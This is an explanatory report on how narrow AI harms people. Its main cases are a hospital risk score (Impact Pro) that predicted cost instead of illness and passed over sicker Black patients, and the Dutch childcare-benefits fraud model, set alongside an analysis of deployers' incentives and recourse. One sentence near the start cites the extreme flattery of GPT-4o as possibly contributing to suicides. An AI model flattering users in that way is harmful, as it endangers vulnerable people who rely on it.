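# Harms of Narrow AI: Who Deploys It, Who Benefits and Who Is Hurt

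## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software that performs one kind of task, such as matching two photographs of a face, ranking search results or predicting what a patient's care will cost. Public debate about the dangers of AI mostly concerns chatbots and software agents that can take on almost any task, or a future machine that outthinks everyone. A separate argument holds that narrow AI can also do serious harm if an organisation acts on its output and the people affected have no good way to object.

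### What "narrow" describes

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system built for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or sorting animals into species. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models that power chatbots, can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

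"Narrow" describes a system's task, and a narrow system can be very good at that task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among several superhuman systems, along with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that play Go and shogi. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) draws on a taxonomy that rates generality and performance separately, so the Go program AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The term applies equally to a credit score from the 1990s and a neural network trained last week to read X-rays. It also applies regardless of method. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of moves, while AlphaFold learned from data.

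The border between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) gives AlphaFold as an example of task-specific AI, but the 2026 safety report classes a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because models of that kind adapt to related jobs such as predicting how proteins interact. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls a system narrow if people must re-prompt or retrain it whenever circumstances change in a way that matters, and by that test most of today's large models are narrow too. That definition may be good for studying autonomy, but it is a poor one for asking whether single-task systems do harm, since it leaves almost nothing to compare them with.

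The ordinary definition works better here, with the addition that a single function of a larger product can be narrow. Face unlock does one thing, even though the phone it is on runs thousands of programs. A general-purpose model also serves a narrow function when it is restricted to one task, as when an agency uses a language model only to mark benefit claims as suspicious. The claimant gets the same letter as they would if the agency used a system built for that task.

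Stronger general models have not replaced narrow ones. The US Government Accountability Office counted AI uses at 11 federal agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Generative uses, which produce content such as text or images, rose from 32 to 282 between 2023 and 2024. All other uses rose from 539 to 828 and still made up about three quarters of the total. "Not generative" is only a rough stand-in for "narrow", and general models have improved a great deal since 2024. But an agency with a working fraud score has no particular reason to drop it because general models have become better at unrelated tasks.

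Much of the best-known safety research does not cover narrow AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) excluded it, while acknowledging that it can be "highly relevant" to risk. The 2026 edition also dropped bias and privacy, which include many of the harms of narrow systems. The Singapore document excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow.

### Three claims that need different evidence

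*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a recent essay in the AI publication Transformer, argues that the fixation on AGI lets people dismiss nearer dangers, because nobody agrees on what AGI is and the threshold feels remote. An expert who wants to build a biological weapon, for example, needs only a model that is good at biology. The essay extends the point to "seemingly benign capabilities", abilities that look harmless or useful when described apart from any use. AI's skill with language has upended the market for translators, and the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o may have played a significant part in several suicides. The essay concedes that one danger, humans losing control of AI, does depend on AGI.

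As evidence about narrow AI this is thinner than it looks. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so the example shows one ability of a general system doing damage, and the bioweapon is a forecast. The essay makes a good case that generality is unnecessary for danger in principle. What has happened in practice is a separate matter, and there the debate tends to run three claims together:

1. Narrow systems have done serious harm.
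2. A system's capability is a poor guide to the harm it does.
3. The people harmed are often not the people whom the system was supposed to benefit.

A handful of well-documented cases can establish that narrow systems have done serious harm. In each case, someone must be able to trace the injury to a decision and the decision to the system's output. There must also be some reason to think the injury would not have happened anyway, which is harder to show because officials accused innocent people long before they had software. If caseworkers used to make 4,000 wrongful accusations a year and a new tool leads to 3,000, the tool has reduced the harm even though it harms 3,000 people.

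A collection of harmful systems cannot establish the claim about capability, because it leaves out the harmless ones. Testing the claim requires measuring capability and harm across a broad set of systems and allowing for reach, since a crude tool that scores ten million people can easily hurt more of them than a highly capable one that scores a thousand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the incident records as showing only a weak link between capability and harm so far. By contrast, in the chatbot paper's table of harms by type of system, chatbots built on language models are the only class with a strong link to every category, while task-specific systems are largely free of the harms that come from conversation and attachment. That is a fair point about kinds of harm, but the table gives little indication of how much harm each type causes. Task-specific systems can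 still hurt people in other ways, such as by stopping someone's benefits by mistake.

Testing the claim that the people hurt are often not the stated beneficiaries requires two lists, one of the people whose benefit the deployer cited to justify using the system and one of the people the system injured. The first list should come from documents of the time, such as contracts and budget papers, because organisations tend to describe their purposes differently after a scandal. If the stated beneficiary is "the public", every victim belongs to it and the claim can never be true. Showing that this happens often also requires counting across many cases.

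Any of the three can hold without the others. For example, a self-driving car that injures its own passenger is a narrow system that harms the person it was supposed to serve.

### Are tools neutral?

An old reply to such arguments is that tools do nothing by themselves. A hammer can drive nails or break windows, and the person who swings it deserves the praise or blame. On this view, face matching is neither good nor bad, and if the police arrest the wrong person, the police are at fault. The neutral-tool view has the merit of keeping attention on people, who, unlike computers, can answer for a decision.

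In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the view that technology is neutral. He argued that a technical design can settle a dispute between groups, sometimes for generations, without anyone voting on it. His most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach. Later scholars have disputed the story, partly because the parkways banned buses anyway.

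His other main example is better supported and closer to the subject of this report. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that was expensive and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of that decade about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner concluded that the researchers wanted a better harvester and did not plot this outcome, but large growers were in a position to collect the gains and farm workers to absorb the losses. The argument about narrow AI does not depend on Winner's stronger claim that some technologies all but require a particular distribution of power, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command.

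The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on algorithmic bias, treats Winner's work as a philosophical foundation of that field. It summarizes his message as saying that the developers of a technology benefit most and people who are already disadvantaged are harmed most. The entry also describes Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 distinction between bias that comes from existing institutions, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that emerges only when people use a system in a particular setting.

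The disagreement is largely about what counts as the tool. An equation that predicts the probability of fraud is about as neutral as a hammer, so the neutral-tool view is right about the capability. It is wrong about a working fraud system, which also has a threshold above which a claim counts as suspicious, a rule about what happens next, a list of the people it screens, and either a procedure for complaints or none. Somebody chose each of those before any caseworker opened a file, and those choices determine who is harmed by the system's errors.

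The developer builds the system, and the deployer decides to use it on or around other people. Misuse is harmful use against the developer's intentions. Harm is by design when the harmful purpose was there from the start. Most of Winner's harvester story involves neither misuse nor harm by design.

### Why anyone adopts a harmful system

In an invented case, a welfare agency uses a tool to screen 100,000 claimants for fraud and stops payments to those it flags. After paying for the software and staff, the agency is $12 million better off. The tool wrongly flags 3,000 people, who each lose $5,000 in missed benefits, late fees and debt, for a total of $15 million. Counting everybody, the tool causes a net loss of $3 million.

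The agency adopts it anyway, and nobody there has to be wicked or bad at arithmetic. The agency compares its own gains with its own costs. Write *G* for its gain after its own costs, *L* for the losses that fall on other people, and *s* for the share of those losses that finds its way back to the agency. Adoption pays whenever

*G* > *s* × *L*.

In the example, 12 is greater than 15*s* as long as *s* is below 0.8, so the agency could compensate three quarters of the losses and still gain overall. Whenever *G* lies between *sL* and *L*, a tool does more harm than good but is still worth adopting for its deployer. This range widens as *s* gets smaller.

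Three things can raise *s*. The law can raise it through compensation, fines or an outright ban. Markets can raise it if the injured people are customers who can leave, though a benefit claimant has no rival agency to go to. Conscience can raise it if officials know and care about the losses. Economists call a cost that the decision-maker does not bear an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI firms because they capture large private gains while individuals, organisations and society at large bear much of the cost. The same reasoning applies to an organisation that only buys the system.

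The formula can make real deployers look better than they are, because it counts the agency's $12 million as a true saving when it may not be. Suppose $4,000 of each person's $5,000 loss is the benefit itself. Then the entire $12 million is money the agency owed to 3,000 people with valid claims, and a budget line headed "fraud prevented" would not show that.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued in 2023 against adding up figures like these at all. It said that an improvement in efficiency from a fraud detection algorithm is "in no way comparable" to the harm of a wrongful accusation, and it called the habit of weighing risk against benefit misleading. Parts of that analysis have aged badly, notably its doubts about what AI would be able to do, but this point does not depend on them. If the agency's gain were $20 million, the sum would be positive, but the 3,000 people would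 receive none of that money and would still be out $5,000 each, some of them with an accusation of fraud on file.

Read as a ban on all weighing of benefits against harms, the Chatham House position would also rule out vaccination programs, which cause rare injuries but save many more lives, and which few people think governments should stop. But a vaccinated person shares in the protection and, in many countries, can claim compensation for an injury. A wrongly accused claimant gets little from a better fraud score and may get no compensation. A total can therefore show that a system is a bad idea, as it does at $12 million, but a positive total isn't enough to show that the system is acceptable. That also depends on who gains and whether the people harmed get anything.

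Totals also don't show who is harmed. Suppose 2,000 of the 3,000 people whose payments were wrongly stopped belong to a minority group of 20,000 claimants. That group's rate of wrongful stops is 10%, compared with 1.25% (1,000 in 80,000) for all other claimants. Members of the group are eight times as likely to lose a payment by mistake, yet the agency can still truthfully report that 97% of all claimants did not have a payment wrongly stopped.

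Each of the 3,000 is a false positive, a case the system flags even though it lacks the property the system looks for. The rates above are shares of all claimants, whereas statisticians usually define the "false positive rate" as the share of innocent people who are flagged. Moving the threshold to reduce false positives increases missed fraud, and vice versa. The agency notices missed fraud as lost money, but it learns of a false positive only if someone complains.

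The gap between groups can arise even if nobody tells the tool who belongs to which. One way is through a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the one that matters. The agency cannot observe fraud directly, so the tool learns from past claims to predict which ones investigators would mark as fraudulent. If investigators spent years looking harder at one neighbourhood, the record holds more marks from there, and the tool will flag its residents more often, even though it may predict the marks very accurately. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of income, which researchers often use to stand for socioeconomic status even though it is doubtful how well one measures the other.

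Whether the 3,000 get their money back depends on recourse, meaning a practical way for an affected person to learn of a decision, contest it and have it corrected. A right of appeal is little use to someone who does not know that a tool flagged the claim, or why. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also notes that the affected people are the ones who spend resources to detect, appeal and correct discriminatory decisions. Someone who would have to spend $1,000 to recover $5,000 has reason to try only if the chance of winning is better than one in five, and can try only if they have the $1,000. Those who give up lower *s*, so weak recourse makes a harmful tool more attractive to its deployer as well as worse for its victims. Chatham House adds that unproven systems tend to be used on people with little political leverage, and gives welfare fraud detection and surveillance in public housing as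 examples.

Public information about recourse is incomplete even where rules require it. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), US agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 as "high-impact". Agencies must describe the safeguards for these uses, including testing, monitoring and appeal processes, but more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. When an inventory entry omits the appeal process, outsiders can't tell whether one exists.

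The high-impact label has a gap because it covers a use only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had presumed 110 further uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not, many of them citing that phrase. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to draw the line at whether AI is part of the decision at all. If a caseworker at the invented agency signs off each stopped payment, even in ten seconds, the agency can say that the caseworker made the decision and that the use is not high-impact.

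### Questions for each case

The same five questions apply to any narrow system that has hurt people.

- **What does it compute?** The answer should name the quantity the system actually predicts or produces, which may be a proxy and may differ from the name on the product.
- **Who deploys it?** This is often a different body from the developer. Among US federal AI uses in full operation whose origins agencies disclosed, Brookings found contractors involved in 72%.
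- **Who was supposed to gain?** The best evidence is what the deployer wrote or said when it adopted the system.
- **Who got hurt?** This includes people who never used the system and may not know it exists, and it calls for rates by group where anyone has counted.
- **Who could have stopped it?** Candidates include a developer who could refuse a sale, an official who could switch the system off, a court, a regulator and the affected person. For each of them it matters whether they knew about the harm, and what stopping it would have cost them.

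## A hospital risk score that measured cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programs for people with complicated health problems. Patients in these programs get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so places are scarce, and hospitals buy software to help choose who gets them. Hospitals and very sick patients both want to avoid emergency room visits.

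*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one of the most widely used products of this kind passed over Black patients who were sicker than white patients it selected. The paper did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells to hospitals through its Optum division. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

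### From insurance claims to a place in the program

At the hospital in the study, selection worked like this:

1. The software took in a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race.
2. It predicted the total cost of the patient's care over the following year. Cost was therefore its target variable, the quantity that a developer trains a model to predict.
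3. The hospital ranked patients by this prediction and automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile, roughly the top 3%.
4. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor some background information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

Doctors and eligibility rules still affected who finally joined, and only about 1.3% of the sample did.

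This procedure makes sense if the most expensive patients are the sickest and the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. As *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes, the assumption about expense replaces a patient's expected benefit, which nobody can observe, with cost, which insurers already record. But two people who need the same care will run up different bills if one of them has trouble getting it.

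Cost was still a reasonable measure of illness to try. Sick people use more care, and claims record spending to the dollar. The hospital also had a financial reason to predict cost, since its contracts with insurers made it bear some of the risk of high costs. Optum's choice was not unusual. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

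### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers can usually see only what a commercial algorithm produces, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the predictions, the target and the patients' health records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital recorded race as patients reported it.

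The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier long-term research, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

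In the study's best-known result, a simulation raised the Black share of patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared a white patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the cutoff were equally ill.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health in the year the software was meant to predict, which no software can know in advance, so it is not a forecast of what a corrected product would do. The simulation also moved only Black patients above the line, although some very sick white patients were presumably below it too. When the researchers trained a working model to predict illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%. That is still much higher than the 14.1% from a model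 they trained on the same hospital's data to predict cost.

The study also did not estimate how many hospital stays or deaths the program would have prevented among the overlooked patients, though it notes that experts widely consider care management effective. It established that the software ranked people wrongly for its stated purpose, on a large scale, but harm to any one patient is an inference from that finding.

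### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Black patients in the study had annual medical costs $1,801 lower than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers matched patients on their specific illnesses. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone was insured. Poverty might, since it makes it harder to travel to a clinic, find child care or take time off work. Distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may also contribute. In one trial cited in the study, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white one. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them were getting care late.

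An invented example shows how this gets into the score. Alice and Beth have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Alice lives near a clinic, has paid sick leave and keeps all her appointments, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth has to take two buses and loses a day's wages for each appointment, so she goes less often, and her care costs $8,000. The hospital enrolls anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. The software predicts both women's costs exactly, so Alice gets the nurse and Beth doesn't. At $2,000 per condition, Beth would need a fifth chronic condition to qualify and a sixth to get the same score as Alice.

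Checking the software's accuracy would not reveal any of this, because its predictions contain no error. The real product's predictions came close to that. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Researchers have proposed several competing measures of fairness, and a buyer who used only one of them, whether the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, would have approved the product.

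Comparing average costs and scores would also have hidden the problem. Black patients in the sample were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. Their average score was slightly higher and their care cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but the difference in spending was too small to match the difference in illness.

A more capable model would not have solved the problem. As long as the spending gap exists, Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." Even if a company had spent years improving Impact Pro's cost predictions, Beth would still have been below the line.

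### What a different target changes

To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, holding back a third of the data for testing. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

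| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the selected patients. These patients account for less of the hospital's total spending, but much of that spending is on care that no nurse could or should prevent. The avoidable-cost model selects about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model. It also finds more of the spending that care management might reduce, so even a hospital that cared only about money had a reason to prefer it.

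Under its contracts with insurers, the hospital would have borne some of the cost whenever a patient it had overlooked ended up in the emergency room. This case therefore differs from those in which a deployer profits from other people's losses, as a welfare agency does when it stops paying valid claims. Industry habit is a better explanation than greed for the choice of cost as the target. The program was for the sickest patients, many of whom were Black, so the people who lost out were among those it was meant to help.

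Counting chronic conditions could still make people with the worst access to care look healthier than they are. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes for years without a diagnosis, and a model can't count a condition that isn't in the record.

Researchers have since asked whether the inputs matter too. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and others, which describes algorithms with the wrong target as "far more common" than those that have the right target but miss it for underserved groups. The same discussion includes a warning that a score aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whichever inputs it uses.

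That may be right about whether there is bias, but the inputs can affect how much there is. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares two models that predict cost in the care management case. The complex one uses demographics, current health and past spending, and the simple one uses only current health. The paper concludes that when the only available target is a proxy, leaving out some predictors can make a tool more accurate at finding people in need and more equitable. For example, a model given only Alice's and Beth's diagnoses cannot tell them apart, so it predicts the average, $10,000, for each. Both predictions are off by $2,000, so the model is worse at predicting cost, but both women get a place.

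### Optum's reply and the case for software

Optum argued that the study had tested the product against a purpose it did not have. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading. It said hospitals should use the cost model as one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

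Obermeyer and colleagues had tested whether doctors correct for the score's bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Doctors were correcting very little of the problem, perhaps because a doctor who gets a list of names has little reason to wonder who is missing from it.

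In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the model's target, replacing it with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

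*Mother Jones' Algorithms can be racist but at least they can be fixed* (2019) argues optimistically that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Without algorithms, people would make these decisions, and even well-intentioned people are biased. A company can change an algorithm's target variable, but changing how thousands of doctors think is close to impossible in the short run.

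This is a good argument, and nothing in the 2019 study refutes it. The researchers had no record of whom doctors would have chosen without a score, so they could not show that the software made selection less fair. But the argument holds only if somebody finds the fault. Beth can't, because hospitals don't notify patients who were not given a nurse. The hospital could have found it, but the score was predicting cost well. The scores in the study date from 2013 to 2015, and the paper came out in late 2019, after a research team had obtained data that companies rarely share.

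It is also unclear whether hospitals ever received a corrected version. In 2019 the researchers were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, and hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Optum was recalibrating the product, according to ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms*. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today", but did not name them. He added that the same fault affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients of any race, which the focus on Black and white patients had tended to obscure.

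### Risk scores and US rules in 2026

STAT News, a health news site, investigated competitors of Impact Pro in 2020 and found the same problem in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study: Healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care* (2020). In response to the research, Milliman, which sells cost-based risk scores, began using Medicare records to check its models for racial bias, and Arcadia promoted a score that combines total cost with predictions of avoidable emergency visits and unplanned admissions. Arcadia's score is closer to what Obermeyer and colleagues recommended, but the evidence for it comes from the company itself.

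Federal rules do not require hospitals to publish which scores they use for care management, so it is hard to say how many still select patients by predicted cost in 2026. According to Obermeyer's Senate testimony, many developers sell cost predictors as measures of "health risk" or "health needs", so product names are little help. He wanted public programs such as Medicare to pay for a product only if its developer states what it predicts and an independent dataset confirms that it does so accurately, both overall and for protected groups. A purchaser could check this without seeing the code. Obermeyer disclosed that he co-founded a company that offers such evaluations for free.

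US policy has since moved away from disclosure. From January 2025, to keep its federal certification, medical record software had to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered. These included the tool's intended use, its known limits, the data behind it and how well it performed, according to *Nonalgorithmic's Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In October 2026 the federal office in charge of certification dropped this requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The change is part of *ONC's Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule that mostly takes effect at the end of December. The office removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed removing, but it still ended the AI disclosure requirement. At the proposal stage, the office argued that nobody had demonstrated the disclosures' clinical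 usefulness and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI, according to *Reed Smith's HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*.

Those disclosures might not have revealed the problem with Impact Pro. Its performance figures would have looked excellent, and the requirement could have excluded a score that a hospital bought separately from its record software. Still, a buyer who read that the "risk score" came from a model of total spending would have known to ask whether spending was a good measure of illness.

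An anti-discrimination rule is still in force. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule that explicitly applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, by Crowell & Moring, lists tools that assess patients' health or determine eligibility for care among those covered, and a care management score appears to qualify. Since May 2025 hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Impact Pro would fall under that duty because it used age and sex. But its fault was that it predicted cost instead of illness, and the rule directs hospitals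 to look at a tool's inputs rather than at what it predicts.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Before the deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025 but left the rest in force. In June 2026 HHS said it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

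Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that hospital leaders have the most direct leverage because they decide which tools to buy and monitor. He recommends an equity audit before purchase and contract terms that require vendors to be open about their products. He also proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve mainly poor patients, which may struggle to do all of this.

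An audit like the one that exposed the flaw in Impact Pro also requires data on patients' race, even when the software doesn't use it. Medicare officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information in July 2025, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), which concerns the ratings of dialysis centers. A hospital can still check a score against its own records if it asks patients their race and they answer.

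## Fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013 to 2019, Dutch authorities used a risk score to help decide which parents had to prove that they were entitled to childcare benefits. Some parents who failed to prove it ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority, reported on it in 2020. The benefit covers up to 96% of costs for the poorest families and about a third for the richest. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so a family may have to return some of the money even if nobody did anything wrong.

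In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The authority used an algorithm that discriminated, and accounts of the scandal often blame it, but the algorithm selected only a minority of the parents whom the state now recognises as victims.

### How the model picked claims

The authority built its "risk classification model" in 2013, when the Dutch press was widely reporting on a scheme in which criminals had used people from Bulgaria to collect benefits. The government presented the model as a measure against organised fraud. It was also supposed to protect applicants from mistakes that could build up into large repayments.

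The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, explained the model to parliament after the authority had retired it. Each month, before payments went out, the software gave every claim awaiting a formal decision a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. New applicants got no money until the check was over, which sometimes took months. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

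For childcare claims, the inputs included income, debts from earlier benefits, whether the applicant had a partner, the number of children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. An official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, also includes the number of times an applicant had moved house or changed payment method. Parents who paid only a small share of the bill often got a much higher risk score.

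Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score too. Staff had included this input because of the Bulgarian scheme and because, in their experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other passports they held, although *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) states that the system penalised dual nationality.

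The model was self-learning in that staff retrained it on the results of finished checks. They gave it thousands of claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, including some that the model had selected and some that staff had picked at random. It therefore predicted whether an official would find an error in a claim, which is a poor proxy for fraud because an error can be as minor as a forgotten signature. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 criticised the authority for confusing errors with fraud.

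As the authority retrained the model on more correct claims from foreign parents, nationality lost most of its predictive value, and the authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. But the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that another input, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality. The authority used it to work out how long someone had been in the country.

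The officials who checked the claims didn't know the scores or the reasons for them. One argument for this is that an official who sees a score of 0.95 may look for something to justify it. But it also meant that when parents asked what had looked suspicious, the officials couldn't tell them.

### From a check to a ruinous debt

In an invented case, Marta is a single mother on a low income whose childcare costs €20,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €19,200, and she is supposed to pay the other €800, but she pays only €700. If the benefit covered 96% of the €19,900 actually paid, she would have to repay the authority €96.

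Until the end of 2019, the authority read the law much more strictly. If information was missing, or a parent had left a small part of her own share unpaid, an official could stop the benefit and reclaim it. Marta would owe the entire €19,200. A well-off parent with the same childcare bill and the same €100 shortfall would owe about €6,700, because the state had paid only a third of the cost.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official could then label Marta a fraudster, however small the error. If a parent with that label owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without investigating, and refused to let her pay in instalments. It used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Families who could not pay at once fell behind on rent or mortgages, and some lost their homes. Parents also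 lost jobs, became ill and divorced.

Many parents never got a proper chance to correct problems with their claims. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency's own study of what happened after the model selected a claim, examined a sample of 600 selected childcare claims. Officials wrote to 448 applicants for information, and 221 of them failed to reply or replied only in part. Officials sent a reminder to only 71 of those 221. The state secretary admitted that the authority sometimes lost documents or recorded them badly and then wrongly cut the benefit, so a missing reply did not always mean that the parent had failed to send one.

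Parents had a legal right to object and appeal, but Amnesty found that the authority consistently refused to tell them which information it considered false or which document was missing. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, also accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so Marta could have lost even if she had proved that her mistake was worth €100.

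The model selected nearly 93,000 childcare and rent benefit claims, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. Applicants lodged only 3,700 objections, about one for every 16 benefits reduced or stopped, and 334 court appeals. Most of the decisions may have been right. Someone who claims rent benefit for a home that doesn't qualify, for example, has little to object to. But people may also not have known what to contest, or may have expected to lose. An agency therefore can't tell from a low number of appeals whether its decisions were good.

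Lack of recourse was therefore itself a cause of the harm. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the same point about automated decisions in general. If Marta had been able to phone someone who could see the problem and accept another €100, the same flag would have taken her an afternoon to resolve.

### Who the families were

Nobody knows exactly how many parents the authority wronged. According to Amnesty, 42,000 had come forward by mid-2021, and 19,000 of them had received compensation.

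Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities placed 1,675 children of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and the end of 2021. This count does not show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal, though people often quote such figures as if the scandal had caused every placement. Debt and eviction can damage a family, but when the agency later compared affected families with similar families outside the scandal, it found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. Other statisticians criticised the method.

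The evidence about the people the model selected is better. The annex *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compares them with everyone who received the childcare benefit. Of the selected group, 23% had a partner, against 86% of all recipients. The selected group's average welfare payment was €1,172, against €123 for all recipients. The state secretary reported unusually many city dwellers, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000 among the thousand highest scores for childcare.

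Even a fair search for expensive mistakes would produce some of this, because poor families get the largest benefits and their errors involve more money. The state secretary offered this as a partial explanation but could not rule out bias. The data protection authority had already ruled in July 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the tax authority in December 2021.

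Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Amnesty reports that civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

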